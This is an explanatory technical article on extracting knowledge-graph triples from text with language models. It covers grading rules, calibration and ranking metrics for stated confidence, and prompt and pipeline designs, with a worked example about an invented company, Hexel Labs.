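# Extracting subject-predicate-object facts from text with language models, and whether their stated confidence is reliable

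## Triples, and how extractions and confidence scores are graded

Information extraction turns prose into records that a computer can store, search and combine. The most common record is the triple, which states one fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Orla Venn, founded, Hexel Labs). A large collection of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which people, firms and places are the nodes and the predicates are the links. For decades, extraction relied on hand-written patterns or on classifiers trained separately for each kind of fact. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can extract triples by following a written instruction. The same instruction can include a request for a number with each triple that indicates how sure the model is.

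Few people can check every triple by hand. If a model's stated confidence were reliable, they could accept the confident triples and compare only the doubtful ones with the source. Researchers disagree about whether it is reliable. Some would use the model's stated confidence, some would compute a score from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated runs, and some would leave the scoring to a separate check. To compare their results, we need to know how each study decided that a triple was right and which property of the confidence score it measured.

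### What a triple can hold

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines the web's standard data model for triples. In this model, asserting a triple means claiming that the relation given by the predicate holds between the subject and the object. A predicate relates exactly two things, so the model can represent a fact involving more than two only indirectly.

This invented passage contains five triples: "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011. Her brother Tomas is its chief engineer." The first sentence needs three, linking the company to its founder, founding year and founding place. The second yields two more, that Tomas is Orla's sibling and that he is the chief engineer of Hexel Labs, provided the extractor correctly resolves "her" and "its". A grader marks an extraction against these five reference triples, called gold labels. Splitting a sentence into triples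 can lose the connection between its facts. If Venn had founded the company in Cork in 2011 and refounded it in Galway in 2015, separate triples would list two years and two cities without showing which year goes with which city.

A schema is a fixed list of the predicates, and often the entity types, that an extractor may use. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, gave their models a schema of 96 relations with definitions. Banko et al. (2007), in *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, introduced the alternative, open extraction, in which the system has no list and words the predicates itself. The 11 million highest-probability triples from their system, TextRunner, included over a million concrete facts and more than 6.5 million abstract assertions.

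Weld, Hoffmann and Wu, in *Using Wikipedia to Bootstrap Open Information Extraction*, describe three differences between traditional and open extraction as they stood before language models. Traditional extraction needed labelled training examples, needed its relations named in advance, and took work that grew with the number of documents times the number of relations. A prompted model needs no labelled examples for either approach, and Lin and colleagues fitted all 96 definitions into one prompt, so the difference that still matters is whether relations must be named in advance. Bian (2025), in *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction*, finds that fixed schemas give precision and consistency but scale poorly and transfer badly to new domains, while schema-free methods are more adaptable and may find relations nobody listed.

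Whether there is a schema also affects grading. With a schema, the founder triple has only one permitted predicate, so a program can compare it directly with the gold label. Without one, the model might write "founded", "set up" or "is the founder of", and someone must decide whether these state the same fact. A schema also determines which facts can count as missing. If it has no predicate for siblings, an extractor that leaves out the sibling relationship has made no error.

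### Supported by the text, or true

Whether the text supports a triple and whether the triple is true are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur. Suppose the passage gives 2011 as the year Hexel Labs was founded, but a company register shows that it opened in 2012. The founding-year triple is false, but the extraction is correct because it matches the passage. Now suppose the model adds a headcount of 40, which isn't in the passage, and the company happens to have 40 employees. That triple is true, but the passage doesn't support it.

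In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) show what happens when extraction errors are not separated from errors on the pages. In their example, five extractors read eight web pages for Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give USA, two give Kenya and two give nothing. Across all extractors and pages, USA and Kenya are each extracted 12 times, so counting votes produces a tie. Giving each extractor its own error rate breaks the tie, because the two unreliable extractors produced six of the 12 Kenya triples but only two of the 12 USA triples. Dong and colleagues report that in their earlier work, extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015), triples backed by 100 combinations of extractor and page were right only 60% of the time, and triples backed by 1,000 were right 75% of the time, because a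 common extraction mistake recurs across many pages.

The W3C standard allows a graph database to record that a source makes a claim without asserting that the claim is true, so it can correctly record that the passage gives 2011 even if 2011 is wrong. It is fair to grade an extractor by whether the passage supports its triples, so the 40 employees are an error whatever the true headcount.

### Counting right and wrong triples

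Suppose a model extracts five triples from the Hexel Labs passage. Three match the gold labels. The fourth wrongly lists Orla's brother's job as hers, and the fifth states the headcount.

| Triple | Gold label? | Returned? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Orla Venn, founded, Hexel Labs) | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| (Hexel Labs, founding year, 2011) | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| (Hexel Labs, founding place, Cork) | yes | yes | 0.90 |
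| (Orla Venn, sibling, Tomas) | yes | no | none |
| (Tomas, chief engineer of, Hexel Labs) | yes | no | none |
| (Orla Venn, chief engineer of, Hexel Labs) | no | yes | 0.90 |
| (Hexel Labs, number of employees, 40) | no | yes | 0.85 |

Precision is the share of returned triples that are correct. Recall is the share of gold triples that the extractor returned. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high.

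precision = correct returned / all returned = 3/5

recall = correct returned / all gold = 3/5

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60

The errors affect the scores differently. The headcount lowers only precision and the missing sibling lowers only recall, but giving the job to the wrong person lowers both, because it adds a false triple and leaves out the true one about Tomas. Dropping the headcount would raise precision to 3/4 and leave recall unchanged. A cautious model that returned only the founder and the year would score 1 on precision and 2/5 on recall. Lin and colleagues saw a milder form of this trade-off when they had the Qwen3.5-27B model reason before answering. Precision rose from 0.421 to 0.510, while recall fell from 0.208 to 0.200. Part of the drop in recall came from 41 of the 500 documents, for which the reasoning version produced unreadable output and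 every gold fact counted as missed.

The F1 score also depends on how results are combined across documents. A grader can pool the triples from all documents and compute a single F1, or compute F1 for each document and take the mean, as *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) does. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) computed both when testing models on reports of cyberattacks. On the same output, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.441 pooled and 0.645 averaged for the names of hacking groups.

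### When two triples match

Grading requires deciding whether a returned triple matches a gold one. Under exact matching, the subject, predicate and object must all be identical. If the model had written "Cork, Ireland" where the gold label has "Cork", exact matching would mark the triple wrong and lower precision and recall to 2/5, though few readers would object to the answer. Lenient matching allows some such differences, and graders must choose how many to allow. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* uses three tiers. The strict tier accepts only exact matches, the medium tier also accepts answers with extra detail, and the lenient tier accepts answers with less detail as well, as long as the core is right.

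Open extraction has to be graded with some leniency, because no list limits how the model may word a fact. A common approach is to give credit for shared words, but this can reward false triples. (Orla Venn, chief engineer of, Hexel Labs) shares five of its seven words, slot by slot, with the gold triple about Tomas, but the other two name the wrong person. Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *BenchIE*, found the same fault in CaRB, a widely used benchmark. In one CaRB sentence, Senator Mitchell is confident he has enough votes to block a measure with procedural actions. CaRB's word-overlap scorer gives perfect precision and a recall of 0.56 to a false triple in which he has "sufficient procedural actions". The correct triple, with "sufficient votes", gets the same precision but a recall of only 0.50.

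BenchIE lists every acceptable wording of each fact, groups the wordings by fact, and returns to exact matching. A system then earns credit once per fact, however many versions it returns. The 300 English sentences needed 136,357 gold triples to cover 1,350 facts, while CaRB had 783 triples for the same sentences. Two annotators spent 80 hours each on this work, which few projects can fund.

A cheaper method is to have another language model judge the matches. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) first pairs returned triples with gold ones by similarity of spelling, choosing the best overall set of pairs, and then asks a model whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing. People checked the model's verdicts on 150 pairs. The matching rule can change the score considerably. *Towards Structured Knowledge* (2025) scored triples from trade agreements under two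 rules, and its best configuration had an F1 of 0.49 with exact matching and 0.57 with a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. If two studies used different rules, a gap of that size could be mistaken for a real improvement.

Some triples can't be clearly graded as right or wrong. Lin and colleagues call a prediction verifiable only if both its subject and its object correspond to entities in the gold labels, and between 10.2% and 18.8% of predictions failed that test. For Claude Sonnet 5, their most precise extractor, precision was 0.528 with the unverifiable triples left out, 0.461 with all of them counted as wrong and 0.588 with all of them counted as right. Gold labels also have gaps and mistakes. These grading problems affect every measure of confidence, since each one compares a confidence score with a grade of right or wrong.

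### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches the rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration has to be measured over a group of triples. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence other than 0 or 1 cannot match the outcome. Small groups give imprecise estimates. With a true accuracy of 0.60, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.22 for five triples and 0.02 for 500. An example with five triples can therefore show how the calculation works, but it is far too small to judge a model.

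Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the items into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the items:

ECE = Σ over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The five returned triples have a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.60, so with all five in a single bin, ECE is 0.31. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) follows the usual practice of using ten bins of equal width. The two triples at 0.95 then fall in the top bin, where accuracy is 1 and the gap is 0.05. The other three fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where accuracy is 1/3, mean confidence is 0.883 and the gap is 0.55. ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.35. It is lower with a single bin because the slight underconfidence in the top two triples offsets some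 of the overconfidence in the other three.

### Ranking

A person deciding which triples to check first needs something else from the score, that wrong triples sit lower than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct item scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one correct and one wrong item

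Three correct and two wrong triples make six pairs of one correct and one wrong triple. The correct triple scores higher in five of them, and the sixth is a tie at 0.90 between the founding place and Orla's supposed job. Counting the tie as half, AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The confidence scores therefore rank the triples well, although they are badly calibrated.

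The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no number has a better expected score than the true probability, and it reflects both calibration and ranking. The example scores 0.31, which matches the single-bin ECE only by coincidence. The measures differ on two variations of the same five triples.

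| Confidence on the five triples | Mean | ECE, one bin | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Every number multiplied by 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 on every triple | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Multiplying every confidence score by 0.66 removes the average overconfidence without changing the scores' order, but finding that factor requires grading a sample first. Assigning 0.60 to every triple is perfectly calibrated on these triples but doesn't help a reader choose which one to check. It still gets a better Brier score than the original numbers, because that measure heavily penalizes a confidence of 0.90 on a wrong triple. Qian accordingly treats calibration and ranking benefit as different quantities, and separates both from consistency, which is whether the model gives the same output when run again.

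### Accepting some triples and checking the rest

The risk-coverage curve is the closest of these measures to what a user does with a score. Pick a threshold t, accept every triple scoring at least t, and hold back the others for a person to check. Then

coverage(t) = accepted triples / all returned triples

risk(t) = wrong accepted triples / accepted triples

Lowering the confidence threshold traces the risk-coverage curve. At 0.95, the Hexel Labs user accepts two triples, so coverage is 40% and risk is zero. At 0.90, coverage is 80% and risk is 25%. At 0.85, the user accepts every triple, and risk is 40%. A user with time to check only one triple in five would check the headcount, the least confident triple, and would still accept the false one about Orla's job.

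This curve has no point at 60% coverage because the two triples at 0.90 must be accepted or held back together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found an existing implementation that treated each item as its own step, even when items were tied. Here that would put the risk at 60% coverage at either zero or one third, depending on which of the two triples came first. The flaw matters for stated confidence because the scores tend to fall in a narrow range. In Qian's tests, more than 97% of the models' self-reports were between 80 and 100 out of 100.

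The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of extracting fields from documents, reports AUROC, ECE and the Brier score but makes AURC its main measure for deciding which extractions go to a person. Joining the example's three points with straight lines and extending the curve flat to zero coverage gives an AURC of 0.115. A perfect ordering of the same triples would still score 0.09, because some of the triples are wrong. The measure's weakness is that a more accurate extractor gets a better AURC even if its confidence numbers rank no better. Excess AURC subtracts the best attainable area, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several works showing that the result still depends on overall accuracy. Comparing confidence signals by AURC is therefore safest when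 they score the same extractions.

### Omitted facts carry no score

Every measure from calibration to AURC is computed only on the triples the model returned, so per-triple confidence gives a user no information about recall. The model missed the sibling triple and the one about Tomas's job, so neither has a confidence score. If it had missed fifty facts instead of two, ECE, AUROC, the Brier score and the risk-coverage curve would be the same.

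Review guided by the scores can also miss facts that the model didn't extract. Deleting the two wrong triples raises precision to 1 but leaves recall at 3/5. A careful checker who rereads the passage and replaces Orla with Tomas raises recall to 4/5, but only because a wrong triple happened to lead them to the right sentence. The fact about the sibling is still missing, because no score leads the checker to it.

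In real documents, the facts without a confidence score can outnumber those with one. The benchmark of Lin and colleagues contains 17,284 gold facts in 500 documents. Of their five extractors, Claude Sonnet 5 recovered the most, at 3,860. All five together recovered 6,131, or 35%, so the remaining 65% had no confidence score from any of them. Finding those facts requires more extraction, which can yield little. Running extraction again on 50 of the documents with two of the models found 54 more gold facts.

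## How language models are prompted to produce triples

A prompt for extracting triples can be a single sentence followed by the text. Longer designs add parts, usually to prevent one kind of error, but every part has a drawback. It may lengthen the prompt, require more calls to the model, or lead the model to omit facts it would otherwise have returned. The simplest additions fit in one prompt, while more elaborate designs split the work across several calls, each using the output of the previous one.

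### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt that only asks for the triples in a passage leaves the choice of facts, wording and format to the model. Small models often get the format wrong. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, tested three models small enough to run on one graphics card, using 15-line passages from a survey article on language models. Without examples in the prompt, Starling 7B and Mistral 7B never produced triples in the required format, and Llama 3 8B did so 10% of the time. With a few worked examples, Starling and Llama always got the format right, and Mistral did so 60% of the time.

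Examples also show the model which facts to extract. *Towards Structured Knowledge* tested this with four prompts, using Llama 3.1 70B to extract triples from trade agreements. It scored the results by exact match against 100 gold triples written by an economist.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| One example | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Several examples | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
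| More examples, including negative ones | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

A negative example shows the model a wrong answer to avoid. For the Hexel Labs passage, it might be (her brother, is, chief engineer), which names neither the man nor the company. In the trade agreements, the researchers wanted to get rid of vague triples such as (Parties, signed, contract). The improvement in the last step can't be attributed to the negative examples alone, because the researchers also added correct examples to the final prompt, told the model to resolve pronouns, and excluded verbs they considered unimportant. They revised each prompt after reading the output of the previous one, so the final prompt may suit these agreements better than other texts.

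### Schemas and definitions

Even with examples, a model may write "founded" for one company and "set up" for the next. A schema in the prompt prevents this, but a predicate's name can be ambiguous. "Location" could mean where a company started or where it is now, and "founder" could take either the person or the company as its subject. Defining each predicate resolves the ambiguity. Many prompts also state each predicate's domain and range, the types of entity it accepts as subject and object.

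Models have more trouble choosing from a schema when it is longer. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on SynthIE, a benchmark of passages that a language model wrote from facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's triple F1 fell from 0.62 with 100 permitted relations to 0.41 with 800. Its F1 for finding the entities stayed at 0.93, so the model's difficulty was in choosing the predicates.

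### A full prompt, with evidence and confidence

The following prompt for the Hexel Labs passage combines an instruction, a schema with definitions, a correct example, a wrong example, and requests for evidence and confidence.

```
Extract facts from the passage as subject-predicate-object triples.

Use only these predicates:
- founded: a person (subject) started an organization (object)
- founding_year: an organization (subject) started in a year (object)
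- founding_place: an organization (subject) started in a town or city (object)
- sibling: a person (subject) is the brother or sister of a person (object)
- chief_engineer_of: a person (subject) is chief engineer of an
  organization (object)
- number_of_employees: an organization (subject) has this many staff (object)

A prompt for extracting triples can tell the model to extract every fact that the passage states and that fits a given list of predicates, and to add nothing from memory. It can also tell the model to replace pronouns with the names they stand for. For each triple, the prompt can ask the model to copy the supporting sentence word for word and give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the passage supports the triple.

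For the passage "Ravi Anand set up Corvane. He has a sister, Mina.", the correct triples are (Ravi Anand, founded, Corvane) and (Ravi Anand, sibling, Mina). The triple (He, has, a sister) is wrong because "He" is not a name and "has" is not in the list of allowed predicates.

Return only JSON in this form:
{"triples": [{"subject": "", "predicate": "", "object": "",
              "evidence": "", "confidence": 0.0}]}

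Passage: "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011. Her brother Tomas
is its chief engineer."
```

JSON is a text format with named fields that programs can read. In this format, the flawed extraction used earlier to explain precision and recall would look like this:

```
{"triples": [
  {"subject": "Orla Venn", "predicate": "founded", "object": "Hexel Labs",
   "evidence": "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011.",
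   "confidence": 0.95},
  {"subject": "Hexel Labs", "predicate": "founding_year", "object": "2011",
   "evidence": "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011.",
   "confidence": 0.95},
  {"subject": "Hexel Labs", "predicate": "founding_place", "object": "Cork",
   "evidence": "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011.",
   "confidence": 0.90},
  {"subject": "Orla Venn", "predicate": "chief_engineer_of",
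   "object": "Hexel Labs",
   "evidence": "Her brother Tomas is its chief engineer.",
   "confidence": 0.90},
  {"subject": "Hexel Labs", "predicate": "number_of_employees",
   "object": "40",
   "evidence": "Orla Venn founded Hexel Labs in Cork in 2011.",
   "confidence": 0.85}
]}
```

The evidence field is meant to expose invented values. A simple program can check that each quotation occurs in the passage and contains the triple's parts. It would catch the headcount of 40, because the quoted sentence doesn't contain that number. The false triple about Orla's job is harder to catch because its quotation is genuine and is about the chief engineer of Hexel Labs. A reader has to work out who "her brother" is to see that the job isn't Orla's.

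Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*. It scores each triple by how much of the triple appears in its quotation. With their weights and threshold, a triple passes only if the quotation contains the subject, the predicate and the object. The true triple about Tomas would fail because the sentence has "its" instead of "Hexel Labs". Triples that fail go on to a looser filter, which mostly checks whether the subject and object appear anywhere in the text. The false triple about Orla would do as well on this second filter as the true one about Tomas.

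Tiwari and colleagues also tested a prompt much like the one above, with domains and ranges, one example, quotations and confidence scores. Used alone on DBpedia-WebNLG, a set of short sentences, it had an F1 of 0.42, while a looser prompt without quotations or confidence scores had 0.66. The strict prompt returned fewer objects that were missing from the text, 11% against 20%. Neither difference can be attributed to the prompts alone, because the looser one ran on a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, which means training it further on labelled examples. Pooling the triples from these two prompts and a third gave an F1 of 0.64, which the filters raised to 0.69. On a second, noisier dataset, the filters raised F1 only from 0.52 to 0.54.

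Although the strict prompt described the permitted predicates, 14% of its triples used others. Software can rule that out.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens the required format permits next, excludes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

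P_constrained(t) = P(t) / Σ over permitted tokens u of P(u), if t is permitted

P_constrained(t) = 0, otherwise

In the Hexel Labs output, the model can write only one of the six listed predicates in the predicate field and only a number in the confidence field. The output is JSON that a program can read, unless a length limit cuts it short.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so the JSON above satisfies every constraint even though it gives Orla her brother's job and includes an invented headcount. A constraint can also cause the model to produce a false triple. Suppose the schema had no predicate for jobs, and the model, partway through a triple about Tomas, assigned a probability of 0.90 to "chief", 0.06 to "founded" and 0.04 to "sibling". Excluding "chief" raises the probability of "founded" to 0.60, so the most likely output is that Tomas founded Hexel Labs. Without the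 constraint, the model would probably have written a predicate outside the schema, which a program could easily detect.

Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, measured the effect of constrained decoding on a system that runs on one consumer graphics card. F1 for relations went from 0.263 to 0.260, while the whole system's running time fell from over 24 hours to under three. About 1% of the extraction responses still had no valid JSON after a retry. The system also turned questions into database queries, all of which were valid, but only 80% produced the right answer.

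### Dividing extraction into steps

Some designs have the model list the entities first, then look for relations among them. For the passage, the list would be Orla Venn, Tomas, Hexel Labs, Cork and 2011. Making the list should discourage the model from inventing names or overlooking Tomas. But an entity missing from the list can't appear in any triple.

In tests by Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, asking the model to list entities and relations before writing triples made almost no difference. F1 was 0.62 with the list and 0.63 without it. The model wrote the list and the triples in one call, so the result may not hold for separate calls. But with an entity F1 of 0.93, there was little for the list to improve. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised F1 only to 0.64.

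The study also tested a three-call design in which the model extracts triples, criticizes them and then revises them, which is meant to catch errors that a second reading would reveal. With plain prompts, F1 was 0.59, lower than with one call, and it fell to 0.53 when each step also covered entities and relations. After automatic optimization, which rewrites the prompts and adds worked examples, the three-call design reached 0.72, the same as the simplest one-call design. These results come from a single model released in 2024, and a stronger critic might do better.

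### Merging predicates after free extraction

Open extraction produces inconsistent predicates, but a later step can standardize them. In Extract-Define-Canonicalize, a method Zhang and Soh published in 2024, the model extracts freely worded triples, defines each predicate, and then replaces predicates that mean the same thing with one standard form. For example, "set up" and "is the founder of" would both become "founded".

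Definitions help because the same word can have different meanings. A merging step that compared only the predicate "runs" might treat (Orla Venn, runs, Hexel Labs) and (Tomas, runs, marathons) as the same relation, but comparing definitions would distinguish them. KGGen, which Mo and colleagues released in 2025, also merges different names for the same entity.

Merging requires extra calls and can introduce errors. Replacing "chief engineer of" with "works for" would remove Tomas's position from the graph. Treating "founded" and "founded by" as the same without swapping subject and object would list the company as the founder of Orla Venn. Sternfeld and colleagues, who extracted 20.8 million triples from 278,625 papers, merged names without model calls by grouping those that share enough sequences of letters. They compared letters because numerical measures of similarity in meaning worked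 poorly on specialized terms.

### Checks against an ontology

An ontology is a schema with a hierarchy of entity types and rules about which types each predicate can connect. Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, use Wikidata's rules for 2,464 predicates to correct freely extracted triples. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. The model extracts triples in its own words and gives a type for each subject and object. It also adds qualifiers, which attach details such as a date or place to a triple.
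2. A search finds the ten Wikidata types closest to each type the model gave, and the model picks the best one.
3. The program finds the predicates that Wikidata allows between the two types, in either direction, and ranks them by similarity to the original. The model chooses one.
4. Another search finds up to ten similar names already in the graph, and the model decides whether any of them is the same entity.

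Showing the model only the predicates that could apply avoids putting thousands of them in one prompt. With the full pipeline, 96.5% of triples conformed to Wikidata's rules, compared with 15.2% without the correction of types and predicates.

A triple can follow the rules and still be false. The check would catch a city listed as a founder, and it can fix a triple whose subject and object are reversed. But it would accept Orla Venn as chief engineer of Hexel Labs, because a person can hold that job at a company, and it would also accept a headcount of 40.

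To test which steps mattered, Chepurova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini use only the graph to answer questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. F1 for the answers was 55.9 out of 100 with the full pipeline, 48.8 without the ontology and 39.4 without qualifiers, so qualifiers helped more than the ontology did. For a company that was founded twice, qualifiers can keep the right year and city with each founding.

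Wikontic also does well on MINE-1, a benchmark in which a language model judges how much of an article's information the graph retains. With GPT-4o, Wikontic retained 84%, KGGen 66% and GraphRAG, a system for answering questions about document collections, 48%. MINE-1 has no complete set of gold triples, so the scores don't measure how many false triples each method added. For each paragraph, Wikontic uses about 12,700 input tokens and 900 output tokens over several calls, compared with 115,000 and 20,000 for GraphRAG.

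### Long documents and second passes

Models miss more facts in longer texts. When Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues joined related passages to make texts ten times as long, recall with the plain prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while precision rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70. Splitting a document into short pieces should recover some of the missing facts, but it can separate a pronoun from the name it stands for. For example, "Her brother Tomas is its chief engineer" doesn't show, on its own, whose brother he is or which company employs him. Jourlin cut each text to 512 characters and lists the lost context as one cause of missed relations.

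One way around this is to replace the pronouns before splitting the text. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (Anuyah, Kaushik et al., 2025) does this and then breaks long sentences into simple ones, so that the model extracts from sentences such as "Tomas is the chief engineer of Hexel Labs." In a test on 23 articles, recall fell below half without the sentence splitting. The method creates more sentences to process, turning 65,175 from medical abstracts into more than 177,000. It also depends on resolving pronouns and other references correctly, and the best model tested had an F1 of only about 63% on that task. If the model resolved "its" to the wrong company, the rewritten sentence would be false, and the extractor would copy the error.

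In a second pass, the model gets the same text again and is asked what it missed. For the Hexel Labs passage, it might find the sibling and Tomas's job. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, run up to two such passes and then merge names such as "USA" and "United States", but they don't measure how many facts the extra passes add. The gain can be small. Repeat runs by Lin and colleagues added only about one gold fact per document. Each pass takes about as much computation as the first, and a model asked for more facts may start inventing them.

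### Automatic prompt optimization

A researcher can have a program search for a better prompt instead of refining one by hand. The program needs some passages with gold labels and a score to maximize, such as F1. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues compared three optimizers. DSPy has a model propose several instructions and sets of worked examples, tries combinations of them and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. APE shows a model a few inputs with their correct outputs, has it write instructions that could have produced those outputs and keeps the one that scores best. TextGrad has a model write a critique of the output and revise the prompt accordingly, which takes at least two calls for every training example in every round. DSPy raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.72, APE to 0.69 and TextGrad to 0.67.

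With DSPy, the researchers also varied the size of the schema and the length of the text.

| Task | F1, plain prompt | F1, optimized prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 relations, normal length | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 400 relations | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 800 relations | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 100 relations, text 5 times as long | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 100 relations, text 10 times as long | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

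Prompt optimization helped more with larger schemas, although the gain didn't grow at every step between 100 and 800 relations. The gain stayed about the same as texts got longer, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that optimization helps more as the task gets harder. An optimized prompt on the longest texts did only as well as a plain prompt on the shortest.

Two of the optimized instructions, 77 and 100 words long, simply describe the task clearly, and each had an F1 of 0.70. Much of the gain from optimization probably comes from the worked examples that DSPy selects along with the instruction, because the gain largely disappears when the examples come from another dataset. With the simplest prompt design, F1 on SynthIE was 0.63 before optimization, 0.72 after optimizing on SynthIE, and 0.59 after optimizing on REBEL, a benchmark made from Wikipedia abstracts. The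 examples seem to teach the model what a particular set of annotators chose to record, so a user with different documents needs labelled passages from them.

Optimized prompts transfer better between models. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 0.62 with a prompt optimized on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 with one optimized on Phi-4. The choice of extraction model mattered more than the choice of model used to optimize the prompt. With the prompt optimized on Llama, F1 ranged from 0.54 for the smallest extraction model to 0.76 for the largest.

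### A gain that did not all come from the prompt

Jourlin reports a much larger improvement, from an F1 of 0.26 to 0.70, for Google's Gemma 4 on 500 samples from DocRED, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages with 96 relations. Jourlin credits this mainly to the design of the new prompt, which listed the permitted relations, gave rules for places, families and creative works, and prohibited the answer "no relation".

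The grading changed at the same time. Jourlin's lenient matching accepts an answer that contains the gold label or shares a significant word with it. With a synonym dictionary, any answer from the same group of relations as the gold label also counts. Some groups contain relations that aren't synonyms. One includes spouse, mother and father, so a model that calls a woman's mother her spouse would get credit. Another includes the opposite relations "located in" and "contains" for administrative areas.

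Jourlin built the dictionary by studying the first version's mistakes and estimates that it corrects about 150 errors. If all 150 became correct answers, recall on the 500 samples would rise by 30 percentage points, while F1 rose by 44 points in total. The new prompt may have prevented some of the same errors, so subtracting 30 from 44 would not isolate its effect. Regrading the old output with the new rules would separate the dictionary's effect from the prompt's.

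Jourlin also compares the 0.70 with a score of 0.039 for the same model with a minimal prompt, and attributes the whole difference to prompt engineering. In that earlier test, the grading program couldn't read 98% of the model's answers and counted them as failures, but the few it could read were all correct. The 0.039 is therefore almost no evidence of how well Gemma 4 identifies relations. When Jourlin applied the same changes to three models whose output was mostly or entirely readable, their F1 scores changed by 0.011 or less.

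The task was also easier than full triple extraction. Jourlin's prompt supplies both entities, so the model only has to give the relation between them and a confidence score. Every pair in the test has a relation, so prohibiting the answer "no relation" can only help. Most pairs of names in ordinary text have no stated relation, so the same rule would produce false ones there. Lin and colleagues had their models find the facts in each document, and the best model recovered only 22% of the gold facts, compared with a recall of 67% in Jourlin's test.

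### Prompted models and trained extractors

The alternative to prompting is to train a model on labelled triples. Jourlin compares the 0.70 with 0.80 for DREEAM, a trained system, but DREEAM also has to decide which pairs of entities are related. Jourlin's other comparison, a 2023 score of about 0.30 for GPT-3, comes from a different benchmark.

Anuyah and colleagues offer a better comparison. They ran their prompted pipeline on 200 samples from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with the best published scores of trained systems.

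| Benchmark | F1, prompted pipeline | F1, trained system |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.757 | 0.936 |
| Wiki-NRE | 0.588 | 0.915 |
| REBEL | 0.629 | 0.740 |

These scores pool all the triples, so common relations dominate them. Anuyah and colleagues use a macro-average to judge performance on rarer relations, and by that measure the prompted pipeline is ahead on REBEL, at 0.658 to 0.510. In their abstract, they describe the pipeline as matching or exceeding earlier results on Wiki-NRE, but the score they report is more than 30 points lower.

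The trained systems probably lead partly because they learn what each benchmark's annotators record, which a prompt without examples from that benchmark can't convey. The prompted pipeline also used Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, and current models might narrow the gap.

Training on too little data can make a model worse. Sternfeld and colleagues labelled 100 passages and fine-tuned their three models on 80 of them. Llama 3 8B had always used the right format when given examples in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it did so only 30% of the time. The share of its triples with a subject or object that didn't match the text rose from 7.9% to 29.8%. The human annotators' share was 7.2%, mostly because they had changed word endings. The researchers kept the prompted version of Llama.

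## What goes wrong: omitted facts, wrong attributions and invented values

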